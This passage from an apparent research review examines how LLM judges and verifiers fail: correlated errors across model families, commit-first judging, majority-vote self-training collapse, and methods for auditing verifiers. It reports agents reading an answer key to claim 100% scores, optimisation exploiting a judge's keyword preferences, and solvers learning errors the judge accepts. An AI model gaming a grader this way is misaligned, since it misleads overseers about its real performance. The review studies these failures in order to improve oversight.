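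| Parsing durations | Standard | 37 and 41 | 100% in both runs |
| Parsing durations | Commit-first | 50 and 75 | 96% in one run, 67% in the other |

The winning program on the interval task wrongly merged intervals that don't touch. The visible tests couldn't reveal the fault because their only relevant example used intervals that do touch. A program that passed these tests already had half the available points and needed only 0.6 out of 1 from the judge to count as a success. The judge gave this program full marks and cited the faulty line as a reason.

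In the commit-first runs, the judge solved each task once before scoring, then graded every candidate against that solution. The judge usually failed the interval task, but the solution it recorded happened to be correct, and the false successes disappeared.

On the duration task, the judge's own solution was wrong. With standard judging, selection had moved past its early errors and ended with correct programs. With commit-first judging, one run stayed at 67% on the hidden checks, the same as the judge's faulty solution, while the evaluator's score was 0.99. Commit-first judging had replaced the candidate's influence with a fixed error of the judge's own, which selection then rewarded in every round.

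These results show that both outcomes can happen, but two tasks with two runs each are too few to show how often. Gozel had set a rule in advance that would have excluded all four tasks, mostly because their hidden tests seemed too coarse, but reported them anyway. The judge's size was also a poor guide to how many false successes it would let through. In a single run on the interval task with standard judging, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 let through only 4.

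Selection can also exploit a judge's preference for certain words. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically rewrote an agent's instructions to improve the agent's scores. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, and the program began to open every explanation with a stock introduction full of them. Selection also inflated the judge's measured agreement with human labels. After its developers tuned it on 15 examples, it matched the human labels on 80% of those examples but only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

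Grading against an answer key does not prevent cheating if the solver can access the key. In the same project, some agents found and read the key, and their reported scores were 100% on six sets of tests where honest runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

### What evaluation software does by default

Developers often start from a template, so Gozel examined the default judge settings and documented examples in eight widely used evaluation frameworks, including DeepEval, LangChain, MLflow and OpenAI Evals. Of the 27 settings, three were for subjective tasks, where committing to an answer in advance makes little sense. None of the other 24 used commit-first judging.

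Nine of the 24 settings used a prompt that had the judge work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view. In Zhou's experiment, a judge working this way accepted 72% of wrong answers, although those answers came from a solver that had trained against the judge. All nine prompts come from one template, which Gozel traced through a copied typo. Another 13 settings gave the judge a reference answer. This may work well when the reference is correct, as it was in the human-reference tests by Krumdick and colleagues, but someone has to supply it.

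The audit covers only what the frameworks shipped, so it doesn't show how companies modify the templates. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators and therefore has a commercial interest in the subject. But Gozel published the package versions and file locations so that others can check each entry.

### Training on a cheap verifier's rejections

Some systems train on the cases a verifier rejects instead of those it accepts. In a cascade, a cheap model (the student) answers every query, and a verifier checks each answer. If the verifier rejects an answer, a more expensive model (the teacher) replaces it. The student can then train on these replacements so that it needs fewer of them in future.

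In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) first measured how many of the student's errors reach users. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier on grade-school mathematics, false acceptance rose from 12% for a student with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion, levelling off among the largest students. The rise is consistent with Zhou, Xu and colleagues' finding that stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch.

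On hard competition problems, replacing GPT-4o mini with a better verifier, GPT-4.1, cut false acceptance from 42% to about 5%. GPT-4.1 sent 46% of the answers to the teacher, and Rajput and colleagues conclude that this gives back the savings a cascade is meant to provide. But 39% of the answers were wrong, so even a perfect verifier would have sent that many. By these figures, GPT-4.1 rejected about 15% of the correct answers, which seems a small drawback given that it caught nearly every error.

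They then trained a student with 7 billion parameters on the teacher's replacements for rejected answers. The verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true error rate among the answers users received rose from 14% to as much as 32%. Without training, the true rate stayed near 13%. This was a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the estimated and true rates.

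The rise in the true error rate probably had little to do with the verifier's blind spot. Training made the student worse with every teacher that Rajput and colleagues tried, apparently because the difficult and differently styled examples disrupted its output format. The experiment shows that the verifier's own estimate can stay flat while the true error rate doubles, but it doesn't show that training on rejections makes errors more convincing.

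Rajput and colleagues also conjecture that a loop that improved the student would eventually stall, because the student would learn only from errors the verifier rejected and would keep making the ones it accepted. If the student initially gets a share q₀ of queries wrong, and the verifier accepts a share β₀ of those errors, the error rate users see would settle near q₀β₀.

None of the loops run on real models improved the student, so this could be tested only in a simulation with a simple classifier. There, the error rate that users would see started at 33%, the value of q₀β₀, and settled at 25%, while the verifier's estimate was about 5%. Some errors were almost certain to persist, because those in the verifier's blind region never entered the training data. The fall from 33% to 25% is more informative, because it means training on detected errors also corrected some undetected ones.

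Rewarding a model for the judge's approval can instead make the errors that the judge accepts more common. In the self-play run in the table above, wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from about 51% to 72% of all the solver's answers. The level q₀β₀ may therefore overestimate the errors that remain after training on corrections and underestimate those that remain after training on approval.

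### Rewarding the most common answer

A model can also grade itself without writing verdicts. In self-training by majority vote, it answers each problem many times, and training rewards every answer that matches the most common one. This resembles commit-first judging, with the most common answer as the judge's committed answer, so it works only where that answer is right.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 answers per problem. On two of three training sets, the gains matched those from training on true answers. On the third, a large collection of difficult competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as agreement between the answers jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which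 earns the full reward because the answers always agree.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with five rewards that a model can calculate from its own outputs, including several measures of its confidence. Better settings delayed the collapse, but even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

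Their analysis explains how a small preference becomes a fixed answer. If each update were fully optimised, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β sets the penalty for departing from the model's previous version. If this factor were 2, a model that began by giving one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise would give the wrong answer 98% of the time after five updates. Real updates shift the odds in the same direction, but by less. When He and colleagues trained a small model on single problems with a confidence reward, the model became more certain of its initial answer in 22 of 25 cases, whether or not that answer was right. In the other three, it switched between right and wrong.

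As with a panel of judges, more votes can't correct a wrong majority. If there are two possible answers and the model is right 40% of the time, the majority answer is wrong 79% of the time with 15 votes and about 95% of the time with 65. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, point out that without outside information, a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

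When a question has more than two possible answers, a model's most common answer can be correct even if the model is right less than half the time, as long as its wrong answers vary enough. But *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of problems where the most common answer was wrong rose sharply with difficulty.

Several changes can prevent or delay the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues used a small set of true answers to stop training when performance peaked, took votes from the original model instead of the one being trained, or trained only on the easiest third of the problems. With 128 or fewer training problems, He and colleagues saw no collapse, perhaps because learning a few answers changes the rest of the model very little.

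Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, kept the reward for agreement but excluded the final answer's text from the update, so training could raise the reward only by changing the reasoning before it. Training then stayed stable, with results close to those from training with true answers. But the reward still favours the most common answer, so this method prevents the model from falling back on one stock answer more directly than it corrects a misconception.

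A few true answers also help if researchers choose them well. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong majority labels as the main cause of collapse. Training stayed stable when researchers corrected the labels that would most change the training signal, but it still collapsed when they used other methods to choose which labels to correct.

### When wrong labels cancel out

Training a model on its own majority vote sometimes corrects a wrong majority, so it does more than strengthen existing answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote and tested it on 134 hard problems outside the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling would produce by chance.

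This happens because each update combines the effects of many problems on the same weights. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If wrong labels pull the weights in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while the effects of correct labels reinforce one another.

If random errors flip each correct-or-incorrect label with probability ε, an answer with true reward r has an expected reward of ε + (1 − 2ε)r. Training compares each answer with the average for its problem, so the constant ε drops out. The expected update keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so flipping 30% of the labels makes it 40% as large.

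Wilson and colleagues compared random label flips with flips that followed the same rule on every problem, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct. The table gives the estimated alignment of each update with the update from true labels. A value of 1 means the same direction, and a negative value means training would move the model away from correct answers. Values slightly above 1 reflect sampling error.

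| Share of labels flipped | Random flips | Flips by a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The harm from wrong labels therefore depends heavily on whether the errors are related. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random flips. A judge that favours tidy or confident work makes a related error on every problem, so larger batches don't average it away. An off-the-shelf reward model (a model trained to score answers) had an alignment of 0.98 in the same test. The deviation is small for a single update, but it is in the same direction on every problem, and training repeats it many times.

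Even with majority votes, the errors did not fully cancel over a whole run. After 20 steps, training on majority-vote labels had raised the accuracy of the majority answer on 500 test problems from 75% to 77%, while training on true labels had raised it to 85%. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors of successive updates added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Their runs ended before the stage at which Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse.

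A model's own verdicts held up better as a reward on a task where checking is easy. He and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. A verifier can check a solution with one short calculation. Around training step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the solver began to exploit the verifier's mistakes, but then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. The verifier still had to carry out the check properly. The 1.7B base model improved with only one of two judging prompts, while the version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just over 60% correct to more than 80%.

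## How often different models make the same mistakes

A model tends to be lenient toward its own errors, and the usual remedy is to have a model from another developer check its work. Lu and colleagues found that a verifier helped most when it came from a different model family than the solver. But a second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Researchers can test how often models make the same mistakes by using public leaderboards, which record how hundreds of models answered the same questions.

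### Wrong answers that match

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used two leaderboards. The leaderboard from the model-sharing company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford University's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options.

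When both models in a pair answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on HELM. Models that picked at random among the wrong options would have matched 12.7% and 33% of the time. Nearly every pair exceeded chance. Random picking is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two people would presumably also match more often than chance.

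More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair, while sharing a developer added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy added about 5 points, a shared developer 7 and a shared base architecture 8. One reason may be that accurate models make few careless errors, so the questions they still miss are those with a tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, because two accurate models would both choose the correct option and be marked wrong.

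Models from different developers don't necessarily behave differently either. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related.

They also used a single model's answers as the answer key for marking all the others, which amounts to commit-first judging of a whole benchmark. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated stronger ones. The size of the error follows from counting the cases:

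judged accuracy − true accuracy = (share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where the judge is wrong and the other model is right)

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks other models' answers correct when they match its own. When the judge and another model both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A weak model gets 50 questions right, including five the judge missed. Both get 15 wrong and give the same wrong answer on nine of them, so the judge gives the weak model 54. A strong model gets 90 right, including 14 the judge missed. Both get six wrong and give the same wrong answer on about four, so the judge gives the strong model about 80. The judge's scores for the two models differ by about 26 points, while their true scores differ by 40.

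### A measure of similarity and what it predicts

Matching on shared errors leaves out the questions that only one model gets wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that uses every question and corrects for accuracy. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

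Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer, averaged over questions, if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For accuracies a₁ and a₂ and questions with n options, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

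Here, accuracy means the average probability that a model gives to the correct option. A κ of 0 means the models agree as much as independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they agree completely.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, with full confidence in every answer. If they were independent, we would expect both to be right on 64% of questions and to give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, for a total agreement of 65.3%. If they are instead both right on 70 questions and give the same wrong answer on seven, they agree on 77%, and κ is 0.117/0.347, or 0.34. About half of the excess agreement here comes from questions that both models got right (70 rather than 64), so κ reflects shared successes as well as shared errors.

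Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models were more similar to each other, especially among models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues also found this accuracy effect, but both studies drew on the same leaderboard, so their results are only partly independent. Both studies date from 2025, so they can't show whether later models have continued to converge.

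A judge's similarity to a model also predicted how generously the judge marked that model's answers. Nine judges marked 39 models' free-form answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong without a reference answer. The scores a judge gave the models correlated with its similarity to them at 0.84 on average. Better models are also more similar to good judges, so accuracy explains part of this correlation, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, remained after adjustment for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

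These are correlations, and nobody has yet made a judge less similar to a solver while keeping the judge's ability the same. The correlations do fit Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers accept more wrong answers when the solver's written reasoning resembles their own.

Similarity also matters when one model teaches another. In weak-to-strong training, a small model learns a task from true labels, then labels new examples, and a larger model trains on those labels. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. Goel and colleagues tested the method with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On average, the larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the small model supervising it had 79.2%.

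The strong model gained more when it was less similar to its weak supervisor. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for their difference in accuracy. A supervisor that shares the strong model's mistakes labels them as correct, so the strong model can learn more from one that makes different mistakes. To look for evidence of this, the researchers trained a copy of the strong model on true labels and picked out the test questions that the copy still got wrong but the weak supervisor got right. The strong model trained by the supervisor answered 42% of these correctly, presumably because it had learned from the supervisor.

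That finding is of limited use for choosing a supervisor, because similarity varied mainly from task to task and hardly at all between pairs of models on the same task. Something else about the tasks may therefore explain part of the pattern. The researchers also dropped several weak models from the analysis because training the strong model on their labels had made it worse on some tasks.

### What changing the family buys

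Gorbett and colleagues tested the remedy more directly by measuring how often two models accept the same false claim. They used 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and claims from five datasets, including simple factual statements, popular misconceptions and film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

The family comparison used two kinds of probe to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. A mass-mean probe scores a claim along the line between the average activations for false and for true claims, while a logistic probe fits the boundary that best separates the two. With mass-mean probes, errors had a correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but false agreement was 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them. With logistic probes, the correlation was lower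 across families (0.35) than within them (0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

This is partly an accident of the sample, because two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in cross-family pairs. The table leaves them out and splits false agreement into the two terms of the formula given earlier.

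| Probe | Pairing | Overlap if errors were independent | Overlap added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Switching to a model from a different family changes only the correlation term in the formula, which is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the two models' errors. For models that accept about 21% of false claims, the product of those standard deviations is about 0.17. In this restricted sample, the mass-mean correlation fell by 0.07, which reduces false agreement by just over one percentage point.

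Better accuracy reduces both terms of the formula. Two models that each accept 21% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, would have 10.4% false agreement. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce that to 8.7%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% would reduce it to 6.8%. False agreement for individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer learns far more by measuring a particular pair's overlap than by checking whether the two models have the same maker.

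Two studies of ordinary text answers also found small differences between model families. Chen compared 15 recent models from nine developers on a mixture of benchmarks and on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared how nine judges from seven families classified the relationship between two sentences.

| Study | Error correlation within families | Error correlation across families |
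|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |

In Kohli's study, the three pairs of models with the most correlated errors each combined models from different families. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for OpenAI's two models.

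This seems to conflict with the larger cross-family gains that Lu and colleagues measured. But these correlations only compare different models, and in the medical experiment each model was most lenient with its own errors. Most of the benefit may come from not using the solver as its own verifier, with the choice of family among other models mattering much less. The verifiers in Lu and colleagues' study also read full written solutions, where related models may find each other's reasoning familiar, whereas a fixed one-sentence claim contains no such reasoning to recognise.

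### Reading activations instead of answers

Two models might reach the same wrong verdict through different internal processes. Their activations would then show disagreements that don't appear in their answers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by comparing probes of the models' activations with the models' yes-or-no answers about the same claims.

Taken at face value, the models' answers produced 30.2% false agreement, largely because the models said yes too readily. The researchers therefore set a stricter standard for counting an answer as a yes, so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. This lowered false agreement to 13.3% for the answers, compared with 9.1% for the mass-mean probes.

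Almost all of this improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy. The overlap expected from independent errors was 9.3% for the answers and 5.4% for the probes, while the overlap added by correlation barely differed (4.0% and 3.7%). If anything, the probes' errors were slightly more correlated than the answers' errors (0.28 compared with 0.25). So the models' internal states held better information than their answers about which claims were true, but the probes still tended to be wrong about the same claims across models.

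The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on labelled claims, while the models answered without examples. The benefit varied by dataset. False agreement fell from 21.0% to 10.2% on popular misconceptions but stayed about the same on simple factual statements. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the mass-mean probes did slightly worse than the models' answers.

### Nine judges and about two votes

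Correlation weakens panels of judges more than pairs of judges, because each extra judge repeats part of what the others have contributed. Kohli measured the loss by having judges decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and the majority's label counted as correct.

The formula for the value of repeated verdicts from one model also applies to a panel, with ρ as the average correlation between the judges' errors. For Kohli's nine judges, ρ was 0.39, which makes them worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

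The effective number describes how much random error averaging removes, but it does not by itself give the panel's accuracy. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, the panel reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a developer would need labels to know which judge was best.

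Even when all nine judges gave a pair the same label, they were wrong on 29 of 319 pairs (9%). If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous labels would have been wrong. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes themselves, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. When the judges reasoned before answering, their errors became more alike, and the panel's effective number of independent votes fell to 1.94.

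Some of these shared errors may occur because the judges read the instructions the same way, with a looser definition of "contradiction" than the annotators used. On the pairs that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the wrong labels were "contradiction", which is the correct label for only a sixth of the whole set. But the panel was worth just as little, 1.99 votes, on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

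Kohli also estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This comparison favours people because Kohli drew the panel's votes from the same hundred labels that define the right answer.

AI judges with different designs can make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text, with three ordinary LLM judges. The test used 5,003 judgements that people had also made, such as how well an essay uses grammar. When one decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86% and 48%.

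The Decider is a retrained Qwen language model, so its design may not differ much from that of the LLM judges. On graded scales, most of the judges also gave lower marks than the human raters, possibly because the models share a stricter grading convention. Passing a decision model's uncertain verdicts to an LLM saved money but added little accuracy. The best such combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with cut-offs chosen using the true labels.

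When every model in a pool gets a question wrong, no way of choosing among their answers can help. Chen proved that pairwise correlations can't determine how often this happens, and also measured it. On 330 competition mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17, or 5.2%. Any vote or system that picks one model's answer could therefore get at most 94.8% right. A forecast based on all the pairwise correlations predicted that every model would fail on only 2.3% of the problems.

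With 17 cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and some of the failures may not be mistakes in reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* tested three models on 15 problems, a very small sample. Eight of the 11 errors were sound attempts that ran into the output length limit. In two others, the models reached the same wrong answer through the same invalid step.

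Multiple-choice tests can hide failures shared by every model, because at least one model in a pool of 67 is likely to pick the right option by luck. When Chen gave models graduate-level science questions without the options, all of them failed the same 12.7% of questions.

### Are the questions just hard?

Models can fail on the same questions without sharing a flaw. Suppose two models each accept 5% of false claims on an easy topic and 55% on a hard one, and their errors within each topic are independent. If both topics have the same number of false claims, each model accepts 30% of them overall, and both models accept the same 15%, instead of the 9% that independence would predict. The error correlation is 0.30, similar to the values that Gorbett and colleagues found, and it comes entirely from the difference in difficulty.

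Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, offers a way to adjust for this. Its simplest form gives each model an ability and each item an easiness:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability + easiness

A two-parameter version also lets some items distinguish strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. After fitting the parameters to the data, an analyst subtracts each predicted result from the actual one and checks whether the differences, called residuals, are still correlated between models.

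In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) compared 395 models on 27,842 items. The median agreement between models, measured with CAPA, was 0.498. After a two-parameter adjustment, the median correlation between residuals was −0.018. Zinner concludes that models fail together mostly because they find the same items difficult.

This analysis is self-published on the website Future Shock and lists "Beacon Bot" as its second author. Some of its results can't be regenerated from the released files. Only 4% of the possible model pairs had enough items in common to qualify. The two medians are different statistics, so the drop between them doesn't measure how much item difficulty explains. In a test of ten models on 1,500 new items, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

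*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) supports the objection but also exposes a weakness in it. The paper reanalyses data from the two leaderboards used by Kim and colleagues, who included Garg. Once the analysis included item difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

This method can miss correlation because it estimates difficulty from the same models whose errors it compares. Ten copies of one model would fail on the same items, but the analysis would classify those items as hard and the rest as easy, and would find no correlation beyond what difficulty explains. Jo and colleagues saw this happen when they included only OpenAI's models from HELM. The models appeared nearly independent, and their correlation emerged only as the researchers added models from other developers.

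Fitting an easiness to each item makes the models' residuals on that item sum to roughly zero. In a large pool, the average correlation between models' residuals will therefore be close to zero, almost regardless of why the models agreed. A median near zero, such as Zinner's, is thus weak evidence that the models fail independently.

Jo and colleagues also gave each answer option its own difficulty. A wrong option that every model tends to choose then counts as a hard item, even though a second model would fail to catch this kind of error. They prove that a sufficiently flexible statistical model can attribute any pattern of agreement to difficulty and ability.

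The adjustment can show whether some models resemble each other more than the rest of the pool. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models that matched developer and lineage rather than strengths in particular subjects. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or the pool was too uniform to reveal any dependence.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, also found patterns that ability and difficulty did not explain, in 1,348 models' answers to 5,761 reasoning problems. Their method places models and problems on a map, where a model does better than expected on the problems close to it. Problems with the same correct answer were often close together. In a task about following directions, for example, the "yes" and "no" problems formed separate groups. Across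 four benchmarks, this grouping was stronger when researchers scored the letter a model chose than when they scored the text of the option.

Some of the structure may therefore reflect models favoring particular answers. This matters for verifiers, which answer yes or no. Two verifiers that both lean toward yes will accept many of the same errors even if they share no misconception.

Kohli avoided the problem of the ten copies by measuring difficulty from disagreement among the hundred human annotators rather than from the models. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar human difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Difficulty for people therefore explained little of the judges' shared error, whereas difficulty for models explains nearly all of the shared error in the leaderboard data. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that many items are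 hard for current models in general without being especially hard for people, and whether to call this difficulty or a shared flaw is largely a matter of wording.

The check fails in either case, because the formula for false agreement doesn't include the cause. In the two-topic example, the models' errors are independent within each topic, so adjusting for difficulty would remove the correlation. But both models still accept 30% of the false claims on the hard topic, compared with 0.25% on the easy one.

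The cause of the mistakes affects what a developer can do about them. If difficult tasks only lead models to different wrong answers, comparing the answers still exposes the mistakes. If models give the same wrong answers but only within one family, a verifier from another family can catch them. If nearly every current model gives the same wrong answers, the developer needs a more accurate model, a person who doesn't share the error, or an external source to check the answers against.

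## Finding the boundary from outside

Before choosing among these remedies, a developer has to find out where the verifier fails. The verdicts don't show this, because the verifier produces the same kind of reasoning and equally confident verdicts on problems beyond its ability as on problems it can solve. Some tests require a sample of problems with known answers, and those that don't can prove much less.

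### Having the judge solve the task

The cheapest test measures whether the judge can do the work itself, without using its verdicts. Gozel had each judge model solve each of the four Python tasks three times and ran hidden checks on the programs. The twelve calls per judge cost about 3 pence for the smaller model and 15 pence for the larger one. The results largely fit the selection experiments, in which commit-first judging did harm on the task that neither judge solved.

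Three attempts give only a rough estimate of a judge's pass rate, though. A judge that passes all three could have a true pass rate below 40%, and one that fails all three could have a rate above 60%. The probe would also have predicted trouble on the interval task, where the larger judge usually failed but happened to commit to a correct program.

The probe also depends on the quality of its hidden checks. Gozel tried them on sixteen deliberately broken programs, and they caught fifteen. They missed a program that reordered the caller's list because the only check for that fault used a list already in order. Two of the thirteen checks also required behaviour that wasn't in the task descriptions. Neither changed the number of false successes, but an auditor should test an answer key in the same way, since a mistake in the key looks like a mistake by the judge.

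### Comparing false acceptances with solving ability

An auditor can use Zhou's bound on commit-first judging to test for anchoring. On problems the solver got wrong, the auditor measures how often the judge accepts the solver's answer and how often the judge fails to solve the same problems without seeing that answer. If the first rate is clearly higher, the judge can't be relying on an independent solution.

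Zhou's mathematics judge accepted about ten times as many wrong answers as this ceiling allows. The medical models that Jin and colleagues tested accepted a similar share of their own wrong answers, but their ceiling was about 92%, and they did not exceed it. To improve, the mathematics judge needed only to commit to an answer first, while the medical models needed better evidence than their own reading of the scan.

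A result above the ceiling doesn't show that the solver's answer swayed the judge, because a judge that accepts nearly everything without working through it will also exceed the ceiling. A result below the ceiling is only weak evidence against anchoring, because a judge can anchor heavily on the solver's answer and still stay below a ceiling of 92%.

The same labels can also be used before training to estimate the risk that the judge's scores will become inflated. Multiplying the false acceptance rate by the solver's error rate gives the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted. Zhou found that this share, measured before training, put the settings in the same order as the later gap between the judge's scores and the true scores. It doesn't predict how large that gap will be.

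### Which errors to test with

Auditors can quickly make as many wrong answers as they want by altering correct ones, but these errors are often easier to catch than a solver's own. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tested a model on wrong answers it hadn't written. The model changed 99% of the answers that had nothing to do with the question, 93% of those that were easy to dismiss, and 75% of the plausible ones. A solver's own mistakes tend to be plausible, since it gave the answer that seemed most likely to it.

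Having a language model write the errors doesn't solve this. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that the model often announced that it was making a mistake, or made one that looked unnatural. A verifier could reject such a solution without understanding the problem.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, accepted only 2.0% of answers with planted errors. It also rejected 39.2% of correct answers, so its low acceptance rate was partly due to strictness. A different verifier, tested on the MATH-500 benchmark, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. Because these are different systems, the gap between them doesn't show how much using planted errors lowered AceMath's acceptance rate.

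Planted errors can still expose a bad verifier. The same review describes tests in which the "solution" was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted these 81% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 67%, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for OpenAI's o1. A verifier that fails this test is clearly unfit, but one that passes may still accept a well-argued mistake.

Errors from an older or weaker solver can mislead in the same way, since Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers catch them more easily. An audit should therefore use wrong answers that the deployed solver gives on the problems it handles in practice.

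### Making a few labels go further

People may be able to label a few hundred answers, while a judge can grade a hundred thousand. The labelled answers can be used to correct the judge's overall verdict. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, a the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. Then

acceptance rate = (1 − e)a + ef

and therefore

e = (a − acceptance rate) / (a − f)

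In the invented example of hard problems near the start of this report, the judge accepted 75% of correct answers (a), 70% of wrong ones (f) and 71% overall, which gives e = 80%. If a small labelled sample had put a at 73% instead, the formula would have given e = 67%. The correction is least stable when a and f are close together, which is when the judge can barely tell right from wrong.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reduce this instability by estimating all three quantities together and restricting each of the judge's two rates to a range. Given the labelled answers, each range has a 75% probability of containing the true rate. This keeps the estimate away from implausible values but introduces some bias whenever a true rate lies outside its range.

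The method lowered the estimate's mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that first groups answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. Squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 30% reduction has about the same effect as collecting 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

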